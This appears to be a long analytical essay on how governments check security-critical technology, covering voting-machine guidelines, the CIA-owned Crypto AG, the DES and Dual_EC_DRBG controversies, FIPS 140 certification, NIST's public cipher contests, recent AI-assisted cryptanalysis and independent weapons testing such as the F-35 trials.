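In December 2006 the committee that drafts the American voting-system guidelines narrowly rejected Rivest's proposal to require software independence. Benlog's *A Real Shame* (2006) quotes one member who wanted "equal scrutiny" for all systems. The committee recommended the requirement the following year, but the Election Assistance Commission did not adopt it until February 2021, in version 2.0 of its guidelines. The commission certified the first system under that version, Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard, in July 2025. Older machines kept their certification, so counties could continue using them.

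In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the commission to amend the guidelines so that voting systems would produce paper records that voters can check. The systems would also not count votes from barcodes or QR codes, except where voters with disabilities need them to. He also told the commission to rescind certificates based on earlier standards. But the commission now has no members, so it cannot amend the guidelines.

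Georgia's legislature had already voted in 2024 to ban counting votes from QR codes from 1 July 2026. But lawmakers failed to find a replacement, and in June 2026 they postponed the change until 2028 (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026, *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*). Some voting-rights activists had asked for a delay because introducing a new system so close to the election might have confused voters.

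## Encryption: buyers who depended on those who knew the weakness

A government that encrypts its messages with a cipher machine has no equivalent of a paper ballot to check the machine against, and using the machine does not reveal whether a third country is reading the messages. To find out whether a cipher is secure, somebody has to try to break it. Many of the people best at breaking ciphers work for intelligence agencies, which may prefer that other governments keep using a weak one.

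### How a weak cipher passes for a strong one

Many electronic cipher machines of the 1970s produced a *keystream*, a long run of ones and zeros that looked random. The sender's machine combined each bit of the message with one bit of the keystream. The receiver's machine, which held the same secret key, produced the same keystream and removed it to recover the message. An eavesdropper who could predict the keystream could read the message too.

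These machines made their keystreams with shift registers, rows of bits that move along one place at each step. The bit at the front comes out, and the machine fills the empty place at the back with a combination of the others. Take a register with four places that starts as 1000, and let each new bit be the sum of the front two, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Its output is

100010011010111

and then the same 15 bits again. The series contains eight ones and seven zeros, as even a split as 15 bits allows, so a test that counts them finds nothing wrong. But anyone who knows the rule and sees four bits in a row can work out all the rest. An eavesdropper can get those four bits by guessing a few letters of a message, such as an ambassador's usual greeting.

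Real machines had much longer registers and combined them in complicated ways. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a reconstruction based on leaked documents, Peter Jenks of the National Security Agency (NSA) found a way in the mid-1960s to make such a circuit look random but remain breakable. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own communications. Jenks's circuit repeated itself at intervals short enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern, according to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a February 2020 *Washington Post* investigation.

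Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, considers making the keys less random than they seem the obvious way to weaken more modern machines. If a key is 128 bits long but the machine derives it from only 40 unpredictable bits, there are about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. A buyer who inspected a thousand keys would almost certainly find no two alike.

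### The company that two intelligence agencies bought

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments from the 1950s. According to Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG*, papers that the NSA released in 2014 show that the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, informally agreed in 1951 not to sell secure machines to certain countries.

In June 1970 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company, each taking half. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped hide the new owners by using shares that carried no names. The BND agreed in 1993 to sell its half to the CIA, which kept the company until 2018.

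The firmest evidence for this comes from *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services. The delegation questioned 32 current and former officials and read the services' files. It confirmed that American and German agencies had owned Crypto AG, and that the company had exported "weak" machines, whose encryption a codebreaker could defeat with realistic effort.

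Most of the other details come from a CIA history of nearly 100 pages and a German counterpart, which journalists obtained but did not publish in full. The GPDel had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic, but found mistakes in its treatment of Switzerland. Its writers also had reason to present the operation as a triumph, so their estimates of its success deserve some caution. One estimate, which the Crypto Museum repeats, is that in 1977 the NSA could read about 57 per cent of the encrypted messages it intercepted, and could have read 29 per cent or less without Crypto AG.

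Accounts based on these papers also disagree. The *Post* puts the price at about $5.75 million, and the museum puts it at 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million. At the 1970 exchange rate of roughly 4.3 francs to the dollar, 25 million francs were worth about $5.8 million, so both figures probably describe the same payment. The *Post* counts more than 120 customer countries, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, counts over sixty. According to the CIA history, Peter Frutiger, a head of research at the company, lost his job in 1977 after repairing weak machines for Syria. He told a Swiss newspaper in 2020 that he had known about the operation and had chosen to leave.

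The owners tried to keep the weaknesses hidden. The company made a secure version of its products for friendly governments and a readable one for the rest. Even before the purchase, the American agencies had agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals to change customers' ideas of how to use a machine safely. From about 1979, a Swedish mathematics professor, Kjell-Ove Widman, met NSA and German codebreakers every six weeks to work out new designs, which he passed to the company's engineers. According to the German history, as quoted in the Daily Herald, a weakness had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

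The company's own engineers were harder to fool. In 1979 Jürg Spörndli found he could break the HC-500 series, the company's main product, if he knew just 100 characters of a message. The series had been on sale for about two years, and the NSA had expected the design to last at least 20. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed a cipher that the NSA feared it could not break. The company had built 50 machines with her cipher before managers noticed, and it sold them to banks to keep them away from governments. Managers replaced engineers' designs with weaker ones from outside, and the chief executive eventually told a few engineers that the company was not entirely free to do what it wanted.

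### Customers who found the flaw and stayed

Some governments checked their machines and found the weakness. By 1976 Italy and Egypt had discovered it in an early electronic model, the H-460. In 1978 Yugoslav officials showed two visiting employees how they had broken another machine. In June 1979 the Argentine navy found the flaw in the HC-500 and summoned the chief executive to Buenos Aires.

The customers' checks worked, but only for the version they had examined. Crypto AG sent Italy and Egypt an improved circuit and gave Argentina a correction that the NSA had designed. Both took more computing power to break, but the NSA could still break them. Each replacement in effect started a new lag, because the customer had to start its analysis again. Dobson and colleagues find that replacement machines usually calmed customers without being more secure.

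Argentina became suspicious again after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and told officials that codebreakers had probably broken an outdated voice scrambler, but that the main cipher machines were unbreakable. They believed him and kept buying. It is still unclear how the British read Argentina's messages. According to the CIA history, the Americans passed intelligence to London, but the Crypto Museum says that the NSA refused to help and that the Dutch navy showed the British how to break the machines.

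A customer that distrusted Crypto AG had few alternatives. The museum estimates that the company supplied 80 to 90 per cent of the world market in the 1970s. When Chile threatened to buy from Datotek, a competitor, Widman replied that Datotek would not get an export licence. He could be confident because the NSA had a say in the licences. Egypt switched to Mils, an Austrian company that the BND controlled at the time. But the museum is unsure whether the BND could weaken Mils's machines, most of which used a method that nobody can break if the operators follow the rules.

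Even a rigged cipher machine could be worth rubber-stamping, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. A government that worried mainly about its neighbours might have been better off with a machine whose messages only a few rich countries could read than with no machine. But the Yugoslavs had broken their machine's encryption without help from the owners, so a neighbour with good mathematicians might have done the same.

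A government that found a flaw could also exploit it. According to the museum, Argentina's real aim in 1979 was to read its neighbours' messages and have Crypto AG promise not to warn them. Other customers were less attentive. The company bribed officials in some countries. When a large Nigerian order yielded no intelligence, according to the German history, a visit to the country revealed that the machines were still packaged in a warehouse.

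In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months. He later told his story to the Swiss press. At least six countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately, according to the CIA history. The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of the company and had never been customers. They had little need for its machines because they had strong ciphers of their own.

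### What Switzerland could check

Swiss officials had better access to Crypto AG than any foreign customer, but they still struggled to prove that its machines were rigged. In 1977 a former head of research told the federal police that American and German intelligence owned the company and ordered it to build in weaknesses. The army's signals office advised getting an exported machine, which took until 1982. A year later its specialists reported that they could neither prove nor conclusively refute the allegation. They had found a mismatch between the machine's circuits and its manual, which might have been tampering or an ordinary mistake.

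In autumn 1993 the Swiss foreign intelligence service obtained reliable information about the company's owners and its weak machines. It used this information to read other countries' messages, later with American consent. When the federal police investigated the company in 1994, the service told them it had no indication that foreign intelligence agencies were behind the company. No defence minister learned the truth until 2019. The GPDel concluded that the ability to check a device's security is inseparable from the ability to exploit its weaknesses. A government that pays for codebreakers to protect itself therefore also has a reason to keep their findings secret.

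Other countries had the same reason. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) mentions that agencies in Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France had cooperated since 1976 in an alliance called Maximator and shared details of weakened Crypto AG designs with one another.

The Swiss government's own machines were mostly secure. Every inspection indicated that Crypto AG had sold it only secure ones. But another Swiss manufacturer, which the broadcaster SRF identified as Omnisec, sold insecure devices to federal agencies, including the intelligence services. The defence ministry learned of this sometime between 2002 and 2008 and closed the security gap.

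The GPDel argued that Switzerland should buy encryption only from domestic companies, because it can inspect their work and influence their designs. The Omnisec case suggests that inspection matters more than nationality, although a foreign supplier might well refuse inspection.

### The Data Encryption Standard

Few buyers can afford their own codebreakers to test a cipher. A public standard could in principle solve this, since one competent body can examine the cipher for everyone. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, the American agency now called NIST, invited proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. It had little cryptographic expertise, so it relied on the NSA to assess the candidates. IBM submitted a design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977.

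Two features of the final DES design worried outsiders. Its key had only 56 bits, while an earlier IBM cipher had used 128. The S-boxes, tables that replace one small group of bits with another, had also changed, and neither IBM nor the government would explain how they had chosen the new ones. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design.

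The suspicion about the S-boxes turned out to be wrong. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the results differ. Breaking the full DES this way takes about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, too many to be practical, but versions with randomly chosen S-boxes require far fewer. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, disclosed that IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. IBM kept this secret after talks with the NSA, because explaining the design would have revealed the technique.

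Critics were right that the key was too short. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would try every key in about 20 hours, and they estimated it would cost $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. According to a declassified official NSA history, the agency had pressed for a 48-bit key, which would have made the search 256 times faster.

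Outsiders could judge the key length with simple arithmetic, but judging the tables required a technique that its inventors were keeping secret. The lag for the tables was therefore about 13 years if it ended with Biham and Shamir. It was negative if the NSA's own assessment before 1977 counts, but the NSA had influenced the design and so was hardly an independent checker. The NSA had used its knowledge to strengthen the tables, which was lucky for American buyers, who had no way of knowing this at the time.

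In the 1990s the American government tried more openly to keep its access to encrypted messages. It promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls, and planned to hold copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Because the arrangement was public, buyers could reject it, and most did.

### A random-number generator with room for a secret

Encryption depends on random numbers, for example to create keys. A computer usually starts with a short random seed and stretches it with a program called a generator. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys. In June 2006 NIST published a standard that described four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others.

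Dual_EC_DRBG uses points on an elliptic curve, which have their own form of addition. Adding a point P to itself s times gives another point, sP. This is quick to calculate, but working out s from P and sP is, as far as anyone has shown, beyond any ordinary computer. The standard gives two public points, P and Q. The generator also keeps a secret number s, called its state, and at each step it does two things:

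- It calculates sQ and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate.
- It calculates sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as its next state.

Now suppose somebody knows a number e such that P = eQ. From one output, this person can recover the point sQ and multiply it by e:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

The horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, which determines all its later output. The generator omits 16 bits from each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possible points and compare the results with the next output, which a computer can do quickly.

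The same thing happens with ordinary numbers if every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. Let Q = 5 and e = 7, so that P = 35. If the state is 20, the output is 20 × 5 = 100, and the next state is 20 × 35 = 700, which leaves a remainder of 94. Someone who sees the output and knows e can calculate 7 × 100 = 700 and get the same remainder. Anyone can work out e from P and Q in this example, but when P and Q are points on a curve, this is practical only for someone who used a known multiple to create them.

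Whoever chose P and Q might have picked them at random and never known e, or might have started with e. The points would look the same either way, so no test of the generator could show which had happened. At a conference in August 2007, 14 months after NIST published the standard, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that e would work as a back door, but they did not accuse anyone of having it.

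NIST kept the generator for another six years. The standard let users create their own points by a method that would have removed the danger, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones. RSA Security, a large supplier of encryption software, had already made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its toolkits. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so. RSA denied that it had knowingly adopted a flawed generator.

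In September 2013 the *New York Times*, using documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator within days, dropped it from a draft in April 2014 and published a revised standard without it in June 2015. Nobody has made e public, so the evidence that the NSA knew it is strong but circumstantial.

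Someone else can also take over a back door of this kind. Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own Q. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. Researchers who examined the code found that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review how the agency had come to approve the generator. The committee consulted seven experts and reported in July 2014 that NIST needed more cryptographers of its own. The committee said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary. The agency had relied on the NSA for DES 40 years earlier because of much the same lack of expertise. The gap persisted even though NIST had since chosen other important standards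 through open competitions, in which cryptographers around the world tried to break the candidates.

### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

American federal agencies that encrypt sensitive but unclassified information must use products certified under the FIPS 140 standard. NIST and a Canadian agency have run the certification programme since 1995. As with voting machines, the manufacturer chooses and pays an accredited private laboratory to test the product. The laboratory gives the product inputs whose correct outputs it already knows, and checks that the product tests itself, controls who can use its keys and erases them properly. At the higher of the standard's four levels, the product must also resist physical tampering.

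These tests show whether a product carries out approved methods correctly, but they do not check whether those methods are secure. While Dual_EC_DRBG was approved, a product could pass by reproducing it exactly, including its published points. In this one respect, certification made matters worse, because it discouraged manufacturers from choosing safer points.

The laboratories also missed some plain errors. In December 2013 OpenSSL's developers disclosed that the Dual_EC_DRBG in the certified version of their widely used free encryption program failed whenever anyone tried to use it. It had passed all the required tests, and apparently nobody had used it enough to notice. Still, the programme catches many mistakes. In an early NIST survey of 164 products, laboratories found security flaws in almost half during testing, when the manufacturers could still correct them.

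Under NIST's schedule, certificates based on FIPS 140-2, the 2001 version of the standard, remain active until 21 September 2026 and then move to a historical list. Agencies may keep the products in existing systems if they accept the risk, but should choose products certified under the newer FIPS 140-3 for new systems. Each certificate covers a particular version of a product, and manufacturers have often waited more than a year for one. When a manufacturer fixes a security hole, an agency may therefore have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version still awaiting its certificate.

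## Encryption standards chosen by public attack before adoption

A FIPS 140 certificate offers no more assurance than the approved cipher behind it. NIST relied on the NSA to judge DES. Since 1997, it has chosen its most important ciphers by publishing the candidates, inviting anyone to break them, and selecting only from those that withstood the attacks.

Publishing a well-designed cipher does little to help an attacker. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a system should stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key, and cryptographers have generally aimed for this since.

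### The Advanced Encryption Standard

NIST announced in January 1997 that it wanted a replacement for DES. It published draft criteria, took comments, and issued the final call that September. Each entry had to encrypt 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Designers had to publish the whole design, explain their choices, supply working code, and promise free use worldwide if NIST chose their cipher.

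Everyone also agreed on what counted as a failure. Cryptographers call a cipher broken if somebody finds a faster attack than trying every key, even one far beyond any real computer. For a 128-bit key, trying them all takes up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion. These ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds, so cryptographers also attack weakened versions with fewer rounds. An attack that defeats seven rounds out of ten gives some idea of the remaining safety margin.

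NIST accepted 15 candidates in 1998 (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*). Many of the entrants were expert codebreakers with a strong incentive to attack their rivals' designs. At the conference where the teams presented their designs, audience members found an attack on MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry. Researchers soon found serious weaknesses in LOKI97 and FROG as well. In August 1999 NIST named five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish.

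Public analysis of the finalists continued until 15 May 2000, and NIST counted every paper proposed for its third conference as an official comment. On 2 October it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published its reasons, so critics could dispute them. Nobody had found an attack on the full version of any finalist, so NIST weighed speed, efficiency and flexibility along with security. It thought that MARS, Serpent and Twofish had larger safety margins than Rijndael, but Rijndael was faster on many kinds of hardware.

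After another round of comments, NIST published the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) on 26 November 2001. From May 2002, federal agencies had to encrypt sensitive data with AES or another approved cipher. In June 2003 the government also allowed AES for classified information, provided that the NSA approved each product and that top secret material was encrypted with the longer keys. The NSA may have known more about AES than it said, but it is unlikely to have let the government's secrets depend on a cipher it expected other countries to break.

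The government had no claim on Rijndael until it chose the cipher, 14 months after NIST finished assessing the first round of attacks. It had therefore assessed the cipher's resistance to publicly known attacks before it acquired any control rights.

### Two late failures

AES protects data once both sides share a key. Computers mostly use RSA or elliptic curves to agree on that key over the internet and to sign documents, but a large quantum computer could break both methods. In 2016 NIST opened a second contest, for *post-quantum* methods that should resist such a machine. It accepted 69 entries in 2017, kept 26 for the second round, and named seven finalists and eight alternates in 2020.

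Rainbow was one of three finalists for signatures. Its public key is a long list of quadratic equations, and forging a signature means solving them without knowing the structure the owner hid in them. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed that about one random guess in 16 reduces the problem to a much smaller set of equations. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022) describes an attack that took 53 hours on average to break the smallest version from the second round. The designers could have made Rainbow bigger, but it would have lost much of its appeal, and NIST dropped it that July.

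The failure of SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, was worse. NIST advanced it to a fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July a user called Doge Protocol (2022) posted *Key recovery attack on SIDH* on NIST's public forum, telling readers about a new paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium. Their program broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about 62 minutes on a single processor core.

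A SIKE secret is a route through a huge network of elliptic curves. In the smallest version, the route has 137 steps with three choices at each, which gives roughly 10⁶⁵ possible routes. Each side also publishes where its route sends certain points, so that both sides arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru combined those points with a theorem from 1997 to test whether the first few steps of a guessed route were right, without knowing the rest. An attacker could then work out the route a few steps at a time, using hundreds of tests instead of 10⁶⁵.

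Larger keys did not help much. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives attack times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three larger versions. A later revision of *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* cut the time for the smallest version to about ten minutes.

These failures are good evidence for the contest because they show that it could expose weak designs. If no candidate had failed, nobody could have told whether the designs were strong or the attackers hadn't tried hard enough. Both schemes also failed before any agency had to use them, so NIST could simply drop them.

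SIKE's underlying method dates from 2011 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*), so it had survived 11 years of public study before it was broken. Rainbow had survived about 17. The schemes that NIST chose could contain flaws that take just as long to find. Passing the contest shows only that nobody who publishes their work has found an attack.

In August 2024 NIST issued its first three post-quantum standards. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures.

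### What the contests leave unchecked

Public testing is slow. AES took almost five years, and the post-quantum standards came nearly eight years after the formal call for entries. Outsiders built their DES-breaking machine during the AES contest. The delay matters even more for post-quantum methods, because adversaries may be recording messages now to decrypt later. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) cites this threat as a reason to act.

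NIST also depends on people it does not employ. Castryck and Decru had grants from the European Research Council and a Flemish research programme, so European taxpayers paid for a test that kept a broken scheme out of an American standard. Researchers choose their own targets, so an unfashionable candidate may survive partly because few people have looked at it.

The NSA still reviewed the AES finalists for NIST and advised it on the post-quantum candidates. Outsiders can now check that advice against their own analysis, which buyers of DES could not do for its substitution tables. But if the NSA knows of an attack and keeps it secret, a contest will not reveal it.

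A sound cipher can still leak its key through careless programming. During the AES contest, NIST judged that table lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks. In 2005 Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer showed that they were, because a processor fetches recently used values faster. They ran their own program on the same computer as a Linux disk-encryption system and recovered its AES key from 65 milliseconds of measurements. No design contest could have ruled this out, because the leak depends on how each manufacturer writes its code.

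A government also cannot hold an open contest for a product that has to stay secret, such as a military cipher whose design it wants to keep from others. It has to rely on the much smaller number of experts who hold security clearances.

### AI joins the attackers

AI systems have recently become serious codebreakers, but they have not broken AES or the post-quantum standards in any practical sense. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports two results from July 2026 by an Anthropic AI model. The model made an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 between 200 and 800 times faster, though the attack still needs an impractical amount of data. Public attacks of this kind had already reached about seven rounds in 2000, so the cipher has held up well. The model also recovered keys from a reduced version of HAWK, a candidate in NIST's continuing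 search for signature schemes, in under four hours on a 96-core server.

In November Anthropic published a more worrying result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its model had found a new attack for quantum computers, which matters because the number of steps it needs grows slowly as the scheme gets larger. If breaking a scheme of size n took 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it took n^(log₂ n) steps, the same doubling would raise the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

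The real attack has the second kind of growth but starts from an extremely high number of operations. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers estimated that it needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards, many more than older attacks need. The panel expects improvements but does not know whether they will ever matter in practice. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, but also asked NIST to standardise methods that rely on different mathematics.

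That advice matters because so much already depends on ML-KEM. It protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare, usually together with an older method (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). NIST has chosen a backup that does not use lattices, but *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the standard for it is unfinished.

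The older encryption methods may be less secure. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses about which are affected, including several that suggest P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The NSA supplied that curve, and NIST adopted it in 2000 without a contest. Even if P-256 is affected, that would be only weak evidence in favour of contests, because cryptographers had attacked elliptic curves in public for decades.

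Both companies are withholding their methods after consulting the government. Withholding an attack is easier to defend when a cipher is already in use than when it is still a candidate. The paper on SIKE, a candidate, harmed almost nobody, but a published attack on P-256, which is in use, could expose traffic that its owners have not had time to protect.

The NSA may want much broader secrecy. Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reports that the agency is considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography research (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The rules could require security clearances and give the government a first look at findings, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). If the limits covered candidates for new standards, NIST would lose some of its best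 attackers and depend more on the NSA again.

### Deadlines for replacing old encryption

Governments have started to order the change, and their dates keep moving forward. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, follows 24 jurisdictions. These are some of the main dates:

| Who must move | Date set | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| British organisations (guidance) | March 2025 | Plan by 2028, most important systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
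| EU member states (agreed roadmap) | June 2025 | Start by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, most others by 2035 |
| US federal agencies, high-value systems | June 2026 | Key agreement by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| US national security systems | Before the 2026 order | New purchases from 1 January 2027 |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the American order brought the main federal deadline forward from 2035. Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031* gives the separate dates for keys and signatures. In October, NIST decided to discourage the use of RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). By 3 December, NIST (2026) was calling for a reassessment, and Soghoian expects an earlier date soon.

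The deadlines could recreate some of the problems that the contests avoided. NIST tested the designs in public for years, but agencies will be buying thousands of products that contain them, each with its own code. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade without the years of planning and testing that went into preparing for Y2K. American counties bought voting machines under similar pressure, but the agencies will at least start with encryption methods that outsiders have tried hard to break.

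### Why outsiders could do the checking

A cipher is much smaller than a voting program. The AES standard runs to about 50 pages, and a student can program the cipher in an afternoon, whereas Diebold's voting program had nearly 50,000 lines. The candidate ciphers also changed little during each round, while Ireland's commission on voting machines never had a final version of the software to test.

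Cryptographers had agreed on what counts as a break, so they could settle disputes quickly. When Castryck and Decru released their attack, anyone could run the program and see whether it recovered the key, without having to trust them or SIKE's designers. The security company NCC Group described its own version about a week later in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*. Diebold could argue that alert poll workers would stop an attack on its machines, but SIKE's designers had no such reply.

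Breaking a well-known cryptographic scheme can also help a researcher's career. The attacks on Rainbow and SIKE were presented at two of the field's leading conferences, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 for solving a small SIKE challenge. By contrast, an engineer who finds a fault in a military helicopter's software usually cannot publish it and may lose their job for trying.

NIST could also wait. While the AES contest ran, agencies strengthened DES by applying it three times, so rejecting a candidate never left them without encryption. The RAF had no such stopgap when its older Chinooks left service for the upgrade.

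Throughout the contest, NIST did have one control right, the power to set standards for federal agencies, but it did not apply that power to any cipher until the attackers had finished. The power probably attracted many of the entrants, who knew the winner would be used around the world.

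## Test bodies set up before the decision they serve

Open contests like NIST's do not suit stealth fighters or telephone equipment, whose makers keep their designs secret. A government that needs to check such products can instead set up a permanent body of testers with access the public lacks, ideally before it has to decide anything.

The United States has had a test body for weapons since 1983, and Britain set one up for Huawei's equipment in 2010. An international group of scientists began designing one for nuclear tests in 1976, twenty years before there was a treaty to enforce. The table also includes the American system for certifying airliners, in which the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking.

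| Arrangement | Who pays | Whom the testers answer to | What they can see | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American weapons testing | Congress funds the office; each weapon programme pays for its own tests | The defense secretary and Congress | Working weapons and all test records | Pentagon officials decide, and may go ahead |
| Huawei's British centre | Huawei | A board led by a British intelligence official | Source code and equipment | Huawei and network operators receive the findings; ministers had no power to order removal until 2021 |
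| Nuclear-test monitoring | Member states | Member states | Data from stations around the world | Each state draws its own conclusion |
| Boeing's delegated checks | Boeing | Boeing's managers and the American regulator | Boeing's design data | The regulator can refuse or suspend approval |

### A law that puts testing before full production

American soldiers' new M16 rifles jammed in combat in Vietnam. In 1971 Congress ordered the Pentagon to report the results of operational tests, and the armed services gave the work to commands independent of the developers, according to the National Academies. But each command reported to the head of its own service, who often wanted the weapon. In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who advises the defense secretary and also reports to Congress. The Senate voted for the office by 91 to 5, according to a letter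 from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production until its initial operational testing is complete. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation must approve the test plan before that testing starts. An older version of the law, OpenJurist's *10 USC 2399*, contains the same rule. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal law, lists further protections: the director decides how many units the Pentagon buys for testing, contractors' employees who worked on a weapon may not run its tests, and a computer simulation alone does not count as a test. The director's control over the plan matters because the programme pays for the testing, and its managers may want fewer tests.

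The director must then report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law doesn't require a good result, so officials can approve full production of a weapon that did badly in testing.

A bad test result can still end a programme. In August 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that had performed poorly in tests, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

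### Almost 1,000 F-35s before the decision

Testers need real aircraft to fly, so the law has to allow some production before testing ends. Officials must give reasons if this early production will exceed 10 per cent of the planned total, but the law sets no maximum. The F-35, a stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin, shows how much a government can buy before then.

F-35 production began in 2006, according to GAO (2025). By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March 2024, the company had delivered roughly 990 aircraft to the American services and foreign customers. This estimate is based on GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024), which gives a total of over 990 in May. Rosenberg (2024) reports that deliveries were suspended when the approval came, so the March total was probably about the same. The company had delivered more than 140 aircraft in a single year while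 production was officially at a low rate.

The main operational tests ran from January 2018 to September 2023. Schmidt (2024), then the director, told a House subcommittee that the tests included 89 open-air missions, 75 trials with live weapons and 64 simulator missions. Schmidt had to recuse himself from questions about Lockheed Martin's products, so his staff briefed the subcommittee on the results.

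The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained a redacted copy of the test report from February 2024. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* describes what it contained:

- The F-35 missed all but one of its requirements for availability, reliability and ease of maintenance. No version was ready to fly more than 62 per cent of the time, against a target of 70.
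- The Air Force's version flew every test mission with its stealth features below standard.
- The gun could not hit its targets because of faults in its design and installation.
- The maintenance software raised so many false alarms that it got in the mechanics' way.

Testers also had trouble getting four of six aircraft into the air, which is roughly what the availability figure implies. If each aircraft is ready 62 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least four will be ready only 59 per cent of the time. At the 70 per cent target, that would rise to 74 per cent.

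POGO goes too far in arguing that any one of these faults is enough to show that the F-35 was not ready for combat. The redactions hide the test office's overall verdict, and both Israel and the United States had used the aircraft in combat since 2018. POGO's criticism of the timing is stronger, because officials approved full production about a month after the report, and some congressional staff had still not seen any version of it that October. But refusing full production in 2024 could not have undone the purchase of almost 1,000 aircraft, on which several allied air forces already depended.

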